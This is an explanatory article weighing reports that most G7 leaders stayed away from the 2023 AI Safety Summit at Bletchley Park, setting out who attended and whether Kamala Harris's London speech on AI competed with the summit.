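# Reports that G7 leaders snubbed the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park

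## The summit and how its guest list became news

The AI Safety Summit was an international meeting about the risks of the most advanced artificial intelligence. The British government hosted it on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park in Buckinghamshire, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. In the weeks before, news outlets reported that most G7 leaders would stay away, and many asked whether this was a snub to the host, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. Besides the factual question of who came, the story included several interpretations: that the absent leaders meant a slight, that US Vice President Kamala Harris's speech in London was a rival to the summit, and that a summit without the biggest names carried little weight.

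The Group of Seven (G7) consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part in its meetings, and the G7 Information Centre (2026) lists the presidents of the European Commission and the European Council alongside the seven national leaders. In the autumn of 2023, the leaders whose attendance was in question were Joe Biden of the United States, Justin Trudeau of Canada, Emmanuel Macron of France, Olaf Scholz of Germany, Giorgia Meloni of Italy, Fumio Kishida of Japan and Ursula von der Leyen, head of the European Commission, the EU's executive. A vice president or minister who comes in a leader's place is a representative rather than a leader, and much of the argument about the summit depends on that difference.

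### Sunak's announcement and Biden's reply

Sunak announced the summit on 7 June 2023, at the start of a two-day visit to Washington. AI was already high on the political agenda. In May, the G7 leaders had discussed it at their summit in Hiroshima, and Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic at Downing Street, the prime minister's office. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, had just published a statement in which dozens of experts put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In its press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, the UK Government promised a gathering of "key countries, leading tech companies and researchers" that would agree safety measures, but it named no guests. It also said all the G7 members had been "united in their ambition" at Hiroshima to take a shared approach, which may help to explain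 why reporters later counted G7 leaders rather than, say, G20 leaders.

Sunak also presented the summit as proof of Britain's standing, which invited people to judge it by who attended. Agence France-Presse, in eNCA's *Sunak announces first AI summit, pitching UK role from US* (2023), described him as fighting an uphill battle to show Britain's relevance after Brexit and said he wanted any future global AI regulator to be based in London. When reporters suggested that a mid-sized country could do little while the United States and the EU were still deciding what to do, he replied sharply, "That mid-size country happens to be a global leader in AI," according to City AM's *Sunak in DC*.

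Biden responded warmly the next day, when the two men took questions at the White House. Biden (2023), in *The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Rishi Sunak*, said that the United States was "looking to Great Britain to lead that effort this fall", and that there was no country in which it had greater faith to find a way through. He endorsed British leadership of the work but did not promise to attend, and the summit did not yet have a date or venue. Reports that he would stay away therefore did not contradict anything he had said at the news conference, though they fit poorly with his description of the two governments as "in lockstep".

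### A small meeting in two parts

The summit was about frontier AI, which the UK Government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. Officials singled out two dangers: misuse, such as help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of human control over advanced systems. They left bias, misinformation and job losses mainly to other international forums. They also capped attendance at around 100 people to keep the discussion focused. The venue also limited numbers. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, told the technology news site UKTN that the size limit was a "downside of Bletchley Park" but had imposed some discipline on the invitations and the agenda (*AI Safety Summit attendees*).

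The UK Government published the programme on 16 October in its *AI Safety Summit* (2023) guidance. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, would open the first day, and delegates from governments, companies, universities and civil society would then split into roundtables, four on the risks of frontier AI and four on what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do about them. On the second day Sunak would convene "a small group of governments, companies and experts" while Donelan met her foreign counterparts. The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023) later reported that Sunak would hold one session with a handful of governments and international bodies on priorities for the next five years, and another with the leading companies.

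Ministers had a full programme of their own, so a country that sent its digital minister was using the summit roughly as its organisers had planned. But the prime minister led the second day, and the group was small enough for anyone to see which governments had sent somebody junior to him. The government had also raised expectations. In a written answer to a member of parliament, which the website Parallel Parliament reproduces, the technology department said that the 100 or so participants would include "world leaders".

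### From "Biden may not come" to "who is coming?"

For most of the summer there was no guest list to report on. The law firm Akin's *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023), dated 10 August, recorded that the government had appointed the technology investor Matt Clifford and the former diplomat Jonathan Black as special representatives for the summit, but had not settled the date or the invitations. The UK Government's *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November* announced the date and venue on 24 August, and included a note to editors promising details of confirmed attendees "in due course".

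Four days later came the first report of an absence. Rolling Out, an American magazine, citing the Telegraph, the London newspaper, and unnamed "Whitehall sources" inside the British government, reported that Biden was unlikely to come and that Harris might take his place. The Telegraph also understood that all the other G7 leaders would receive invitations. The British sources said Biden's absence would be a blow to Sunak, but the account included no White House explanation for it. The opposition Labour Party quickly warned that Sunak "risks embarrassment on the world stage". The embarrassment story was therefore circulating more than two months before the summit, and before the government had begun its formal talks with other countries, which the technology department dated to 4 September in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023).

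A second note from the same law firm, Akin's *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023) of 15 September, said that the leaders of two G7 countries, Macron and Trudeau, had "reportedly confirmed" that they would attend, as had Commission president von der Leyen and US vice president Harris. The note cited no newspaper or official for this, and within a week a better-sourced report cast doubt on von der Leyen's attendance. In *EU considering whether to attend Britain's AI summit, spokesperson says*, a Reuters report of 22 September, Coulter (2023) quoted an EU spokesperson as saying that the formal invitation had gone to Věra Jourová, one of the Commission's vice presidents. The spokesperson added, "We are now reflecting on potential EU participation."

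That is hard to reconcile with von der Leyen having confirmed. She may have privately told London that she would come while her officials were still deciding, or someone in London may have presented a hope as an acceptance. Either way, the September line-up is poor evidence of what anyone had promised. That matters for Trudeau, whose absence looks like a withdrawal only if he had first accepted, and Akin's only support for that was the word "reportedly". Coulter was more careful, writing that Harris was among the leaders expected to attend but that it was largely unknown who else had been invited, let alone accepted.

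Bloomberg's *Sunak’s AI Guest List Risks Falling Short as Leaders Hold Back* (2023) turned the guest list into a news story on 21 October, eleven days before the summit opened. It reported that Scholz and Trudeau would join Biden in skipping the summit, while Macron and Kishida had yet to decide. That left Meloni as the only G7 leader apart from Sunak to have signed up.

Bloomberg attributed this to "people familiar with the matter", who asked for anonymity because the plans were not final, which meant the list could still change. Still, this was much stronger reporting than the August and September items. Ten further reporters contributed to it, and as well as saying who would be missing, it named who would come instead: the industry minister François-Philippe Champagne for Canada, the digital minister Volker Wissing for Germany, and Harris with the commerce secretary Gina Raimondo for the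 United States. The same sources said every invited country was sending somebody senior.

Bloomberg also reported that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had planned to come but now probably would not because of the war with Hamas in Gaza. The war had put von der Leyen's visit in doubt as well. Bloomberg gave no reason in the cases of Scholz and Trudeau. Anand Menon, who directs the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told the reporters that the summit was about Sunak "appearing as a world leader", adding, "so it does matter who turns up".

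Over the next few days, reports about who would attend became less clear again. On 23 October UKTN still thought Macron likely to attend, but cited no source, and noted that France was planning its own AI summit for the same month. Reuters reported that day, in Cyprus Mail's *Britain aims for global leadership role with AI safety summit* (2023), that the EU would not confirm even Jourová's attendance; its spokesperson was still "reflecting", the same wording as a month before. On 24 October a guest article in UKTN, *Leaving out startups will undermine AI Safety Summit* (2023), mentioned Scholz's "reluctance" to attend as a known complication, without citing a source. Three days earlier, Bloomberg's sources had said only that he was not coming.

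On 26 October, Allen (2023) announced in *Statement by Press Secretary to the Vice President Kirsten Allen* that Harris would travel to Britain from 31 October to 2 November, give a policy speech in London on the first day of the summit and "represent the United States" at Bletchley Park on the second. This confirmed the main point of the August story, that Harris would attend in Biden's place. Allen gave no reason for the substitution.

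Von der Leyen's attendance was also no longer in doubt by the end of the month. By the time the summit opened, an Associated Press story carried by the Macau Daily Times listed her among the participants, along with UN secretary-general António Guterres, and she appeared in the group photograph on the second day. Macron's and Kishida's attendance remained uncertain. On Monday 30 October, two days before the opening, reporters still could not say for certain which leaders would be there.

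### A host who would not name his guests

The British government caused much of this uncertainty. Between August and the end of October it maintained, with little change, that it would name attendees later. When Bloomberg asked about the missing leaders, officials replied that "we do not confirm attendees this far in advance", that this was "entirely normal for summits of this nature", and that they were confident the right people would come.

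There is a case for not naming guests in advance. Leaders' plans do change late, as the war in Gaza had just shown, and a host who announces a president who then cancels is worse off than one who said nothing. It is also awkward for one government to announce another's travel plans, and the White House evidently preferred to announce Harris's itself.

But the government made an exception to this rule for China. In September the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, said publicly that Britain had invited Beijing, as James and Young reported for Reuters. Ministers then defended the choice in parliament, arguing in a written answer, UK Parliament's *China*, that they could not keep the public safe from AI while excluding "one of the leading nations in AI tech". On 26 October the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the BBC that China had accepted, adding that "we will wait to see everyone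 who actually turns up", according to James and Muvija M. So the government could discuss a guest's invitation, and even the reply, when it had a political reason to. It had one with China, whose presence was controversial within Sunak's own party. It stayed silent about the leaders of its closest allies, and the reports about them came from anonymous sources.

Because Sunak had ruled out discussing names, he could not easily respond if an unnamed source said a leader was not coming. He could not easily name another leader who was, nor could he explain that the absent one had a clash of dates or had never accepted. At a briefing on 30 October, Downing Street had to deny that world leaders were snubbing the summit, and Sunak's spokesman had no updated list to offer. "I'm not going to get into the ins and outs of invite lists," he told reporters, according to The Independent.

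The government published a list of attendees the next day, 31 October, the eve of the summit, according to the revision history of the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) introduction page. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) list of confirmed attendees covers 27 foreign governments, along with companies, universities, campaign groups and international bodies. It includes Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United States and the European Commission, so no G7 member had boycotted the summit. But the list names no individuals, so it didn't show whether Germany, for example, was sending its chancellor or a minister, which reporters had been asking about since August. On the morning the summit opened, The Irish News' *Who is and is not coming to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) observed that much of the attention had gone to whom the government could get to attend.

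The government kept to this line after the summit. In late November 2023 a member of parliament asked for the invitation and attendance lists, and the minister Saqib Bhatti referred the member to the published list of organisations, as Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) shows. When another member asked in January 2024, the government replied that officials were still following procedures to comply with data protection law and that a more detailed list would appear "in due course", according to Street Guide's *AI Safety Summit* (2024).

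## Who took part, and whether the absences were a snub

The government's list of attendees named countries rather than people, so reporters could not be sure who was coming until the leaders met on the second day, 2 November. The fullest account of that day comes from the American press pool, a small group of reporters who travel with the vice president and share their notes with other news organisations. *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 2, 2023* (Green, 2023) describes Sunak greeting leaders at the door of the mansion and counts 23 people in the group photograph. It lists von der Leyen, Meloni, Guterres, Germany's vice chancellor Robert Habeck and Australia's deputy prime minister Richard Marles under "world leaders". A photo caption in AFP's *Political and tech leaders tackle AI safety at inaugural summit* (2023) also names Bruno Le Maire, the French economy minister.

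Harris then sat to Sunak's right at a circular table with about half a dozen other leaders, by Green's estimate. An unnamed official told Green that the leaders of Japan, South Korea and Singapore had joined by video.

The room was half full partly because the organisers had planned a small meeting. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement on that day's talks with the AI companies, lists ten countries and the EU as taking part. Twenty-eight countries had agreed the Bletchley Declaration, the summit's statement on AI risks, the day before. China attended the first day but was not invited to the more sensitive talks on the second, AFP reported. Three of the eleven governments joined by video, and of the eight that attended in person, only Britain, Italy and the EU were represented by a leader. The chair's statement describes all eleven as represented by "world leaders",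 but that includes Le Maire and the Canadian industry minister, so the phrase doesn't show how many leaders took part.

### The attendance record

Official records settle most of the individual cases. The Italian government's *President Meloni attends AI Safety Summit* (2023) says that Meloni came to Bletchley Park and met Sunak separately that morning. Reuters' *EU's von der Leyen to attend Britain's AI summit* (2023) says that von der Leyen's visit appeared in her official calendar on 27 October. Pool reporters saw her walk into the session talking to Harris.

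Kishida took part online from his office in Tokyo, according to the Japanese prime minister's office. The leaders' session was due to start at 12:30 p.m. in England, which was 9:30 p.m. in Tokyo. Komori Takuo, a parliamentary vice-minister and much more junior than Kishida, represented Japan in person at the ministerial-level meeting, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, KOMORI Takuo's Participation* (2023).

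François-Philippe Champagne attended both days for Canada, and the Government of Canada's *Canada helps shape global dialogue on the responsible and safe use* (2023) does not mention Trudeau. Nothing in the British statement, Green's notes or AFP's report suggests that Macron or Scholz joined remotely.

| G7 member | Leader | How the leader took part | Who represented it in the leader's absence | Source |
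|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Justin Trudeau | Not in person; video reported but unconfirmed | François-Philippe Champagne, industry minister | Government of Canada |
| France | Emmanuel Macron | Did not take part | Bruno Le Maire, economy minister | AFP |
| Germany | Olaf Scholz | Did not take part | Robert Habeck, vice chancellor and economy minister | Green; AFP |
| Italy | Giorgia Meloni | In person | – | Italian government |
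| Japan | Fumio Kishida | By video | Komori Takuo, parliamentary vice-minister, at the ministerial-level meeting | Japanese prime minister's office; Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications |
| United States | Joe Biden | Did not take part | Kamala Harris, vice president | Green |
| European Union | Ursula von der Leyen | In person | – | Green; AFP |

### Whether Trudeau joined by video

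The Guardian reported that Trudeau dialled in, as Kishida did. That would group him with Kishida rather than with Macron and Scholz, but the Canadian evidence suggests otherwise. The Canadian Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister's itinerary for Thursday, November 2, 2023* (2023) does not mention the summit. Trudeau was due to speak at a Sustainable Finance Forum at 9:00 a.m., meet the Swiss president, Alain Berset, shortly before noon, and attend question period at 2:00 p.m.

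Trudeau could still have joined by video. The leaders' session was due to begin at 8:30 a.m. Ottawa time, and his itinerary opens with an unspecified entry for private meetings. If the forum was close by, he could have spent twenty minutes on the call and still made his speech. But Green heard that the leaders of Japan, South Korea and Singapore had joined by video, with no mention of Canada. She also noted that Sunak thanked Kishida and the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, in his remarks. Sunak badly needed well-known names, so he would probably have thanked Trudeau too if he had joined, although Green doesn't mention any thanks to Singapore either.

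Later releases from Trudeau's office are better evidence. When he joined the next AI summit by video, in Seoul in 2024, his office issued a release the same day. Its February 2025 summary of his trip to the third summit, in Paris, recalled that he had attended Seoul virtually, but mentioned Bletchley only as a summit that the UK had hosted. His office never publicised a video appearance at Bletchley, probably because he didn't make one. The Guardian may still have had its information from somebody in the room, so its report could be right, but it is unconfirmed and more likely than not a mistake.

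### How the count changes

Of the six national leaders other than the host, one came in person. Counting video participation brings the number to two, or three if the Guardian was right about Trudeau. All six countries had a representative there. Including von der Leyen adds one to each of these figures and brings the total number of leaders to seven.

The claim that "most G7 leaders stayed away" is true of travel, since five of the six national leaders other than Sunak, the host, did not make the trip. On the best evidence, it is also true of participation, because four of the six took no part at all. If Trudeau did join by video, though, only three took no part, which is exactly half, and "most" is wrong. Adding Sunak to the three who would then have taken part gives four of the seven national leaders. That count is arithmetically fair, but few people would include the host.

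Press accounts both understated and overstated the G7 leaders' participation. Africanews wrote on the opening day that Meloni was the only G7 leader attending. She was the only visiting G7 national leader there in person, but the report did not mention that Kishida would take part the next day. In December 2023 a commentary in The Japan Times listed Trudeau among those who attended, alongside Harris, von der Leyen and Meloni. The writer cannot have meant that Trudeau attended by video, because the commentary separately said Kishida joined virtually. Trudeau's published itineraries put him in Ottawa and Toronto on 1 November and in the Ottawa area on 2 November.

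### What would make an absence a snub

A leader's absence is a snub only if the host invited the leader and had reason to expect a yes, the leader could have come, and the leader declined in a way that was meant as a slight or that the host could fairly take as one. An absence that fails any of these tests may still be a disappointment, or a sign that the leader had higher priorities.

The evidence about invitations is second-hand. The Telegraph reported in August that it understood all the G7 leaders would be invited, and the government later refused to release its invitation list. The evidence that Britain had reason to expect the leaders to attend is weaker still, and exists only for Macron and Trudeau. Akin mentioned both in an unsourced note in September, and a UKTN report in October, also unsourced, mentioned Macron. None of these reports said that Biden or Scholz had accepted. By contrast,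 the EU's formal invitation had gone to Jourová, and von der Leyen then came as well.

Macron has the strongest explanation for his absence, since he was in Central Asia during the summit. He arrived in Kazakhstan on 1 November for his first official visit, at the invitation of President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan and France Strengthen Bilateral Relations Following Macron's Official Visit* (2023). The President of Uzbekistan's *French President to Pay an Official Visit to Uzbekistan* (2023) dates his visit to that country to 1 and 2 November. Citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, Kun.uz reported in *Macron coming to Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan to discuss issues of uranium supply* (2023) that the trip aimed to secure France's energy supply and reduce the two former Soviet republics' dependence on Russia. No French president had visited Uzbekistan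 since 1994.

It isn't known which commitment came first. Britain had announced the summit's dates on 24 August. The Central Asian trip was public by 26 October, when Kun.uz's *Emmanuel Macron to visit Uzbekistan* (2023) reported it, five days after Bloomberg had described Macron as undecided about Bletchley. Two official visits with business forums are hard to arrange in five days, so French officials were presumably planning them while Britain still hoped he would come. If Macron chose those dates knowing about the summit, he ranked it below uranium and Russian influence. Sunak might have minded, but putting energy security first is not obviously an insult. Macron could also have joined by video from Uzbekistan, where the session would have begun at 5:30 p.m., but there is no sign that he did.

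**Biden** had never promised to come, and the White House gave no reason for sending Harris. On 3 November, the day after the summit ended, he hosted the first official gathering of the Americas Partnership for Economic Prosperity, a trade framework of 12 countries, as The Canadian Press' *In the news today* (2023) reported. Attending on 2 November would have meant flying back overnight to receive his guests, which is possible but tight, though he could have attended on 1 November without that problem. Neither the White House nor Downing Street is known to have given this as the reason. The White House handled the substitution courteously. It announced the change a week ahead and sent the vice president, who told reporters as she left that Sunak "has shown great leadership" in bringing the leaders together. There is a separate dispute over whether the speech she gave in London the day before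 undercut that courtesy.

**Scholz**'s absence is the least documented. Newspapers accused him by name of a "snub", and in October The Independent covered reports that he might snub the summit, with Downing Street "confident" that key players would attend. Neither Bloomberg nor the later agency reports gave a reason for his absence, and the German government does not seem to have published one, so there is no way to tell whether he could have come. The only informative detail is that Germany sent someone more senior than expected. In October Bloomberg's sources had expected the digital minister, Volker Wissing, to represent Germany, but the German in the second day's group photograph was the vice chancellor. A government that wanted to show contempt for the summit would hardly have upgraded its representative.

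Judging by his diary, **Trudeau** could have come more easily than the other absent leaders. On 1 November he was due at a meeting of his party's caucus and then at the Ontario Economic Summit in Toronto, according to the Canadian Prime Minister's Office, and he was to meet Palestinian Canadian families who had lost relatives in Gaza. On 2 November he had the finance forum, a meeting with the Swiss president and question period, and on 3 November he had Biden's trade summit. He could not lightly have cancelled the meeting with the bereaved families, but the rest looks like the ordinary work of a prime minister, much of which he could have moved with two months' notice. His office published no reason for his absence.

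Trudeau may have chosen to stay at home, but his government showed no sign of disdain for the summit. Champagne chaired a first-day discussion on the misuse of frontier AI. *Canada looks to make mark at U.K. AI Safety Summit* (Hemmadi, 2023) cites an unnamed source with knowledge of Ottawa's plans, who said that Canada wanted to leave its "fingerprints" on the summit and might second researchers to Britain's new AI safety institute, a government body for testing advanced models. Champagne welcomed the institute in the UK government's closing press release and said Canada looked forward to working with it.

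The war between Israel and Hamas, which began on 7 October, may well have made a trip to England harder to justify, particularly for Biden, but it explains very little about why Trudeau was at an economic conference in Toronto. None of the four absent G7 leaders is known to have cited the war, and von der Leyen came in spite of it. The war had already made Netanyahu's visit unlikely, and it also took up some of the time of those who did travel. Harris and Guterres spent about 20 minutes between sessions discussing aid to Gaza, and Green reported that the meeting had been a priority for Harris as she prepared for the trip.

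### What the host and the allies said about it

On 30 October, reporters asked whether Sunak felt that his international counterparts were snubbing him. "No, not at all," his spokesman replied, according to *Downing Street denies AI summit being snubbed by world leaders* (Wingate, 2023). He said Britain had brought together the right experts, businesses and "world leaders and representatives", and called hosting the first such summit a "significant achievement". By adding "and representatives", he conceded that some leaders would be absent. The denial is otherwise weak evidence, because a spokesman would have said much the same whether or not Sunak was annoyed.

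The G7 leaders' joint statement of the same day deserves more weight because the absent leaders put their own names to it. It was about the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's effort to agree common principles for AI, and ended with the leaders saying that they "look forward to the UK's AI Safety Summit". The official American text (Government Publishing Office, 2023) and the Canadian one (Global Affairs Canada, 2023) both contain these words. Biden, Macron, Scholz and Trudeau therefore publicly endorsed the summit two days before they missed it, which leaders who mean to slight a host do not usually do.

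The statement's friendly closing line is limited evidence that the other G7 leaders did not snub the summit. Sunak was one of the seven leaders behind the statement, and it would have been surprising if his colleagues had refused to include the line. They also made no commitment about who would attend. The main news in the statement was the G7's own code of conduct for AI companies, which somewhat supports the claim of a snub.

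The case that the absences were a snub comes mainly from Politico. As quoted in The Week's *Will Rishi Sunak's AI summit be a success?*, Politico reported that the summit had "strained relations with allies" in the United States and the EU, who saw it as an "irritating distraction" from their own, arguably more substantial, initiatives. It suggested that the shortage of star names "could point to" this. In the days before the summit, the G7 issued its code, Biden ordered AI developers to share safety information with the authorities, and ministers from France, Germany and Italy met in Rome to call for an "innovation-friendly" approach to regulation in Europe. Officials who had worked on any of these had reason to be impatient with a British event that would take the headlines.

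If this were why leaders stayed away, however, the EU should have been absent too, and its president came. Politico's account is good evidence that officials were irritated, but it doesn't connect their irritation to any particular leader's decision, and it says only that there "could" be a connection. Having a competing initiative seems, if anything, to have been a reason to take part. Italy was about to take over the G7 presidency, and Sunak used his meeting with Meloni to offer support for its AI plans, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni* (2023). Kishida held the presidency that year and used the leaders' session to promote the Hiroshima process, as Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2023) noted a few days later.

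## Whether Harris's London speech was a rival event

Harris attended the summit but gave her main speech on AI at the US embassy in London, about 50 miles from Bletchley Park, on 1 November, the summit's first day. Bilbassy-Charters (2023), in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023*, timed the speech from 1:44 to 1:59 p.m. and put the audience at around 250, more than twice the number the summit had room for. At about 5:40 p.m. Harris met Sunak at Downing Street, where she was due to stay for dinner. The next day she was at Bletchley Park from just before noon until nearly 5 p.m. She took part in two sessions, one with other governments and one that also included companies and civil society groups, according to Green.

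Some British critics accused Washington of trying to overshadow the summit. They could have meant that Harris's speech took press attention away from Bletchley Park, that the United States used it to claim the leadership Sunak wanted for Britain, or that it contradicted what the summit was about. The evidence is much better for some of these charges than for others.

### What Harris argued and announced

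Harris (2023), in *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, began with AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons, which people call existential threats because they could end humanity. She said these threats were profound and demanded global action, but that others were already causing harm and "to many people, also feel existential". If a faulty algorithm gets an old man kicked off his healthcare plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, a young father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition, and a democracy whose citizens cannot tell fact from fiction. She therefore argued that AI safety had to cover the "full spectrum" of risk, from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals.

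Harris used "existential" in two senses. A threat to humanity's existence could kill everyone, while losing a healthcare plan is existential only in that one person's life may depend on it. Somebody who worries mainly about extinction could reply that the two differ enormously in scale and that extinction is irreversible. Her conclusion doesn't depend on the double meaning, though. If safety means protecting people from harm by AI, harm to one person counts, and she never said that it matters more than a bioweapon. More tellingly, she did not mention loss of human control over AI, one of the two dangers the summit's organisers had singled out. Sunak (2023) had raised it six days earlier in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*.

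Harris announced four new measures in the speech:

- a US AI safety institute;
- draft rules for the federal government's own use of AI, under which agencies would have to assess the impact of their systems, consult the public and let people appeal;
- the support of 30 countries for an American declaration on military AI, which includes legal reviews and compliance with humanitarian law;
- $200 million from ten philanthropic foundations for work on AI in the public interest.

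The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) lists three smaller items that she didn't mention: a virtual hackathon to build tools against AI-generated robocalls, a call for international standards on labelling authentic and AI-generated content, and a planned pledge with the 38-country Freedom Online Coalition on government use of AI. It also names 31 supporters of the military declaration rather than 30. They include Britain and the other five G7 countries, so Sunak's government had already backed part of what she was announcing.

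### The executive order and the two institutes

Two days before the speech, on 30 October, Biden had signed Executive Order 14110. Much of it told federal agencies to write guidelines and reports, but one part applied directly to AI companies. Under the text in the Federal Register (2023), the commerce secretary had 90 days to start requiring developers of the most powerful models to report:

- their training plans;
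- who holds the model weights, the numbers that determine a model's outputs, and how the company protects them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to bring out dangerous behaviour.

Until officials set other criteria, the reporting requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Owners also had to report very large computing clusters. The Defense Production Act made the reports compulsory, but this part of the order did not require companies to get approval before releasing a model. The order is no longer in force, and a January 2025 order in the Federal Register (2025) refers to it as revoked.

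The safety institute caused more trouble, because Sunak had announced "the world's first AI Safety Institute" on 26 October and the Americans announced theirs on 1 November. Harris said in London that day that she and Biden "have established" an institute. Taken literally, this would put it ahead of the British one, which formally launched on 2 November. But Harris overstated its progress, because the American institute was still a plan. Raimondo (2023), in *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, told the delegates at Bletchley Park the same day that the United States "will create" an institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards agency. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) also uses the future tense, and the White House wrote that the government "is establishing"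 the institute.

Raimondo and Harris also treated Britain differently in their speeches. At Bletchley Park, Raimondo welcomed the British institute and committed the American one to a formal partnership with it. Her published text is the version prepared for delivery, but Sandle and Holton of Reuters confirm that she made the commitment in the room. Harris, speaking at the embassy, presented only an American achievement and mentioned neither the partnership nor the British institute.

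### Competing for press attention

This charge has the most direct evidence. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) reported that Harris spoke away from the conference "to allow for more press attention", and that her team was pleased with the attention she got. Bloomberg stated the motive as fact without attributing it to anyone, but the arrangements are consistent with it. The speech began at 9:44 a.m. in Washington, a convenient hour for American news. The White House had invited reporters to sign up for it in Allen's statement of 26 October, and afterwards it circulated a list of the coverage, which The American Presidency Project's *In Major Speech, VP Harris Outlines Administration's Vision* reproduces. All four stories on the list came from American news organisations. One, from the Associated Press, mentioned the summit before Harris in its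 headline, so the speech did not simply push Bletchley Park out of the news.

There was also some competition for guests. *US Vice President Harris calls for action on 'full spectrum'* (MacAskill and Coulter, 2023) cites two sources who said Harris had invited research groups to a closed-door event at the embassy on the same day, which meant some people might have to leave the summit early. Sachin Dev Duggal, the founder of the London AI company Builder.ai, called this "a huge issue" that undermined the summit's focus. A source in Britain's technology department was calmer about the American announcements but said, "We would obviously prefer it if guests didn't leave early." It isn't known how many did, if any. Bilbassy-Charters's notes mention a closed meeting with embassy staff after the speech but no event for researchers.

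The Independent's *Vice president Harris sets out measures to tackle ‘full spectrum’* quotes a Downing Street source as saying "It's all part of it" and reports the source's comment that No 10 was pleased to have so many people in the country talking about AI. The programme partly supports this relaxed view. The first day was for ministers and experts, Raimondo represented the United States, and Harris missed nothing on the leaders' day. Still, she arrived in Britain on 31 October and could have spoken that evening, or saved her announcements for Bletchley Park. The speech was a rival event in that it competed for coverage, though it was short and the White House had publicised it six days ahead.

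Sunak had also arranged an event that could draw attention away from the summit, a public interview with Elon Musk on its second day. Stickings wrote in *Kamala Harris to urge AI summit to look beyond doomsday risks* that Musk's appearance could overshadow the politicians' jockeying.

### Competing for leadership

American officials were open about wanting the United States to lead on AI. A White House background note, which Bilbassy-Charters passed on to other reporters before the speech, said that Harris would "re-assert US global leadership on AI" and that only the United States could catalyse global action as it did. Harris said that American domestic policies should "serve as a model for global policy". She mentioned the summit in a single sentence, and named the G7 and the United Nations as international bodies with which the United States would keep working. She went further the next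 day, calling American action "potentially immodestly" an inspiration to other nations (Harris, *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters in Bletchley*, 2023).

Sunak wanted much the same role for Britain. His new institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team that had spent four months preparing to evaluate advanced models, and British officials hoped other countries would rely on it for testing. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* calls it a "new global hub" that would put the country in "prime position to become the home of AI safety". An American institute with some of the same tasks made that harder. Most of the leading developers were American. Sunak had an advantage because they had chosen to give Britain privileged access to their models, but Biden's order gave Washington a legal power to demand test results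 from them. Britain could still have the better testers, but it could no longer expect to be the only government the developers dealt with.

Anand Menon, the think-tank director who had said before the summit that it mattered who turned up, told Bloomberg, "The US definitely cut across the summit." He called the timing of the American announcements "insensitive" because Sunak was trying to show that Britain was in the lead. Stickings, in *Kamala Harris launches US push to shape AI 'in the public interest'*, described the American institute as an imitation of Sunak's. GZERO Media (2023) thought Sunak had lost "some of his thunder" to Biden's order because it gave people more to study than the summit did.

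A British official, however, told Bloomberg that the Americans had informed London about their institute months earlier and that the announcement was meant to coincide with the summit. An American official said that the two governments had worked very closely on the summit and on the policy announcements. Both officials had an interest in playing down a quarrel, so the partnership between the two institutes is better evidence than their word. Raimondo included it in her speech on 1 November, and the British launch release the next day quoted her as saying that the institutes would work "in lockstep". Officials rarely arrange such a partnership overnight. The two governments also followed through on the commitment by later signing a memorandum, which Raimondo described as its culmination in *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*.

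If the British official was right, Sunak's government knew that an American institute was on the way when he promised the world's first. He may have brought his announcement forward to claim the title first, but there is no direct evidence of this. Either way, it would be hard to argue that the Americans copied him at the last minute. This would not refute Menon's complaint about the timing, because a host can know about an awkward announcement for months and still wish it had come a week later.

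Sunak never expressed such a wish. He told Harris at Downing Street that her speech was "incredibly significant", and at his closing press conference he called the American institute "a very welcome development". When Politico asked whether Washington had stolen his thunder, he answered, "I think actually the opposite," in an interview that the campaign group Tech Oversight (2024) quotes on its website. But he needed American support for the summit and could hardly have said anything else, so his praise reveals little about how he felt.

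Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, argued in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that the summit had acted as a "forcing function" on the United States, because a smaller country had set a date by which the superpower needed something to show. In a more optimistic country, he thought, people would have taken quiet pride in this instead of saying that the Americans had upstaged them. The British official's account supports him on timing, but Martin gives no evidence that the summit changed what was in the order. The White House had already been working on AI for months and had secured voluntary commitments from leading companies in July. The summit probably affected the timing of Washington's action more than its content.

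Martin and Menon can both be right. A deadline set in London may have hurried the Americans, who may then have used the occasion to advertise their own leadership. They did compete with Sunak for leadership, but they had also agreed to work with him, and there is no sign that they meant to damage his summit.

### Contradicting the summit's agenda

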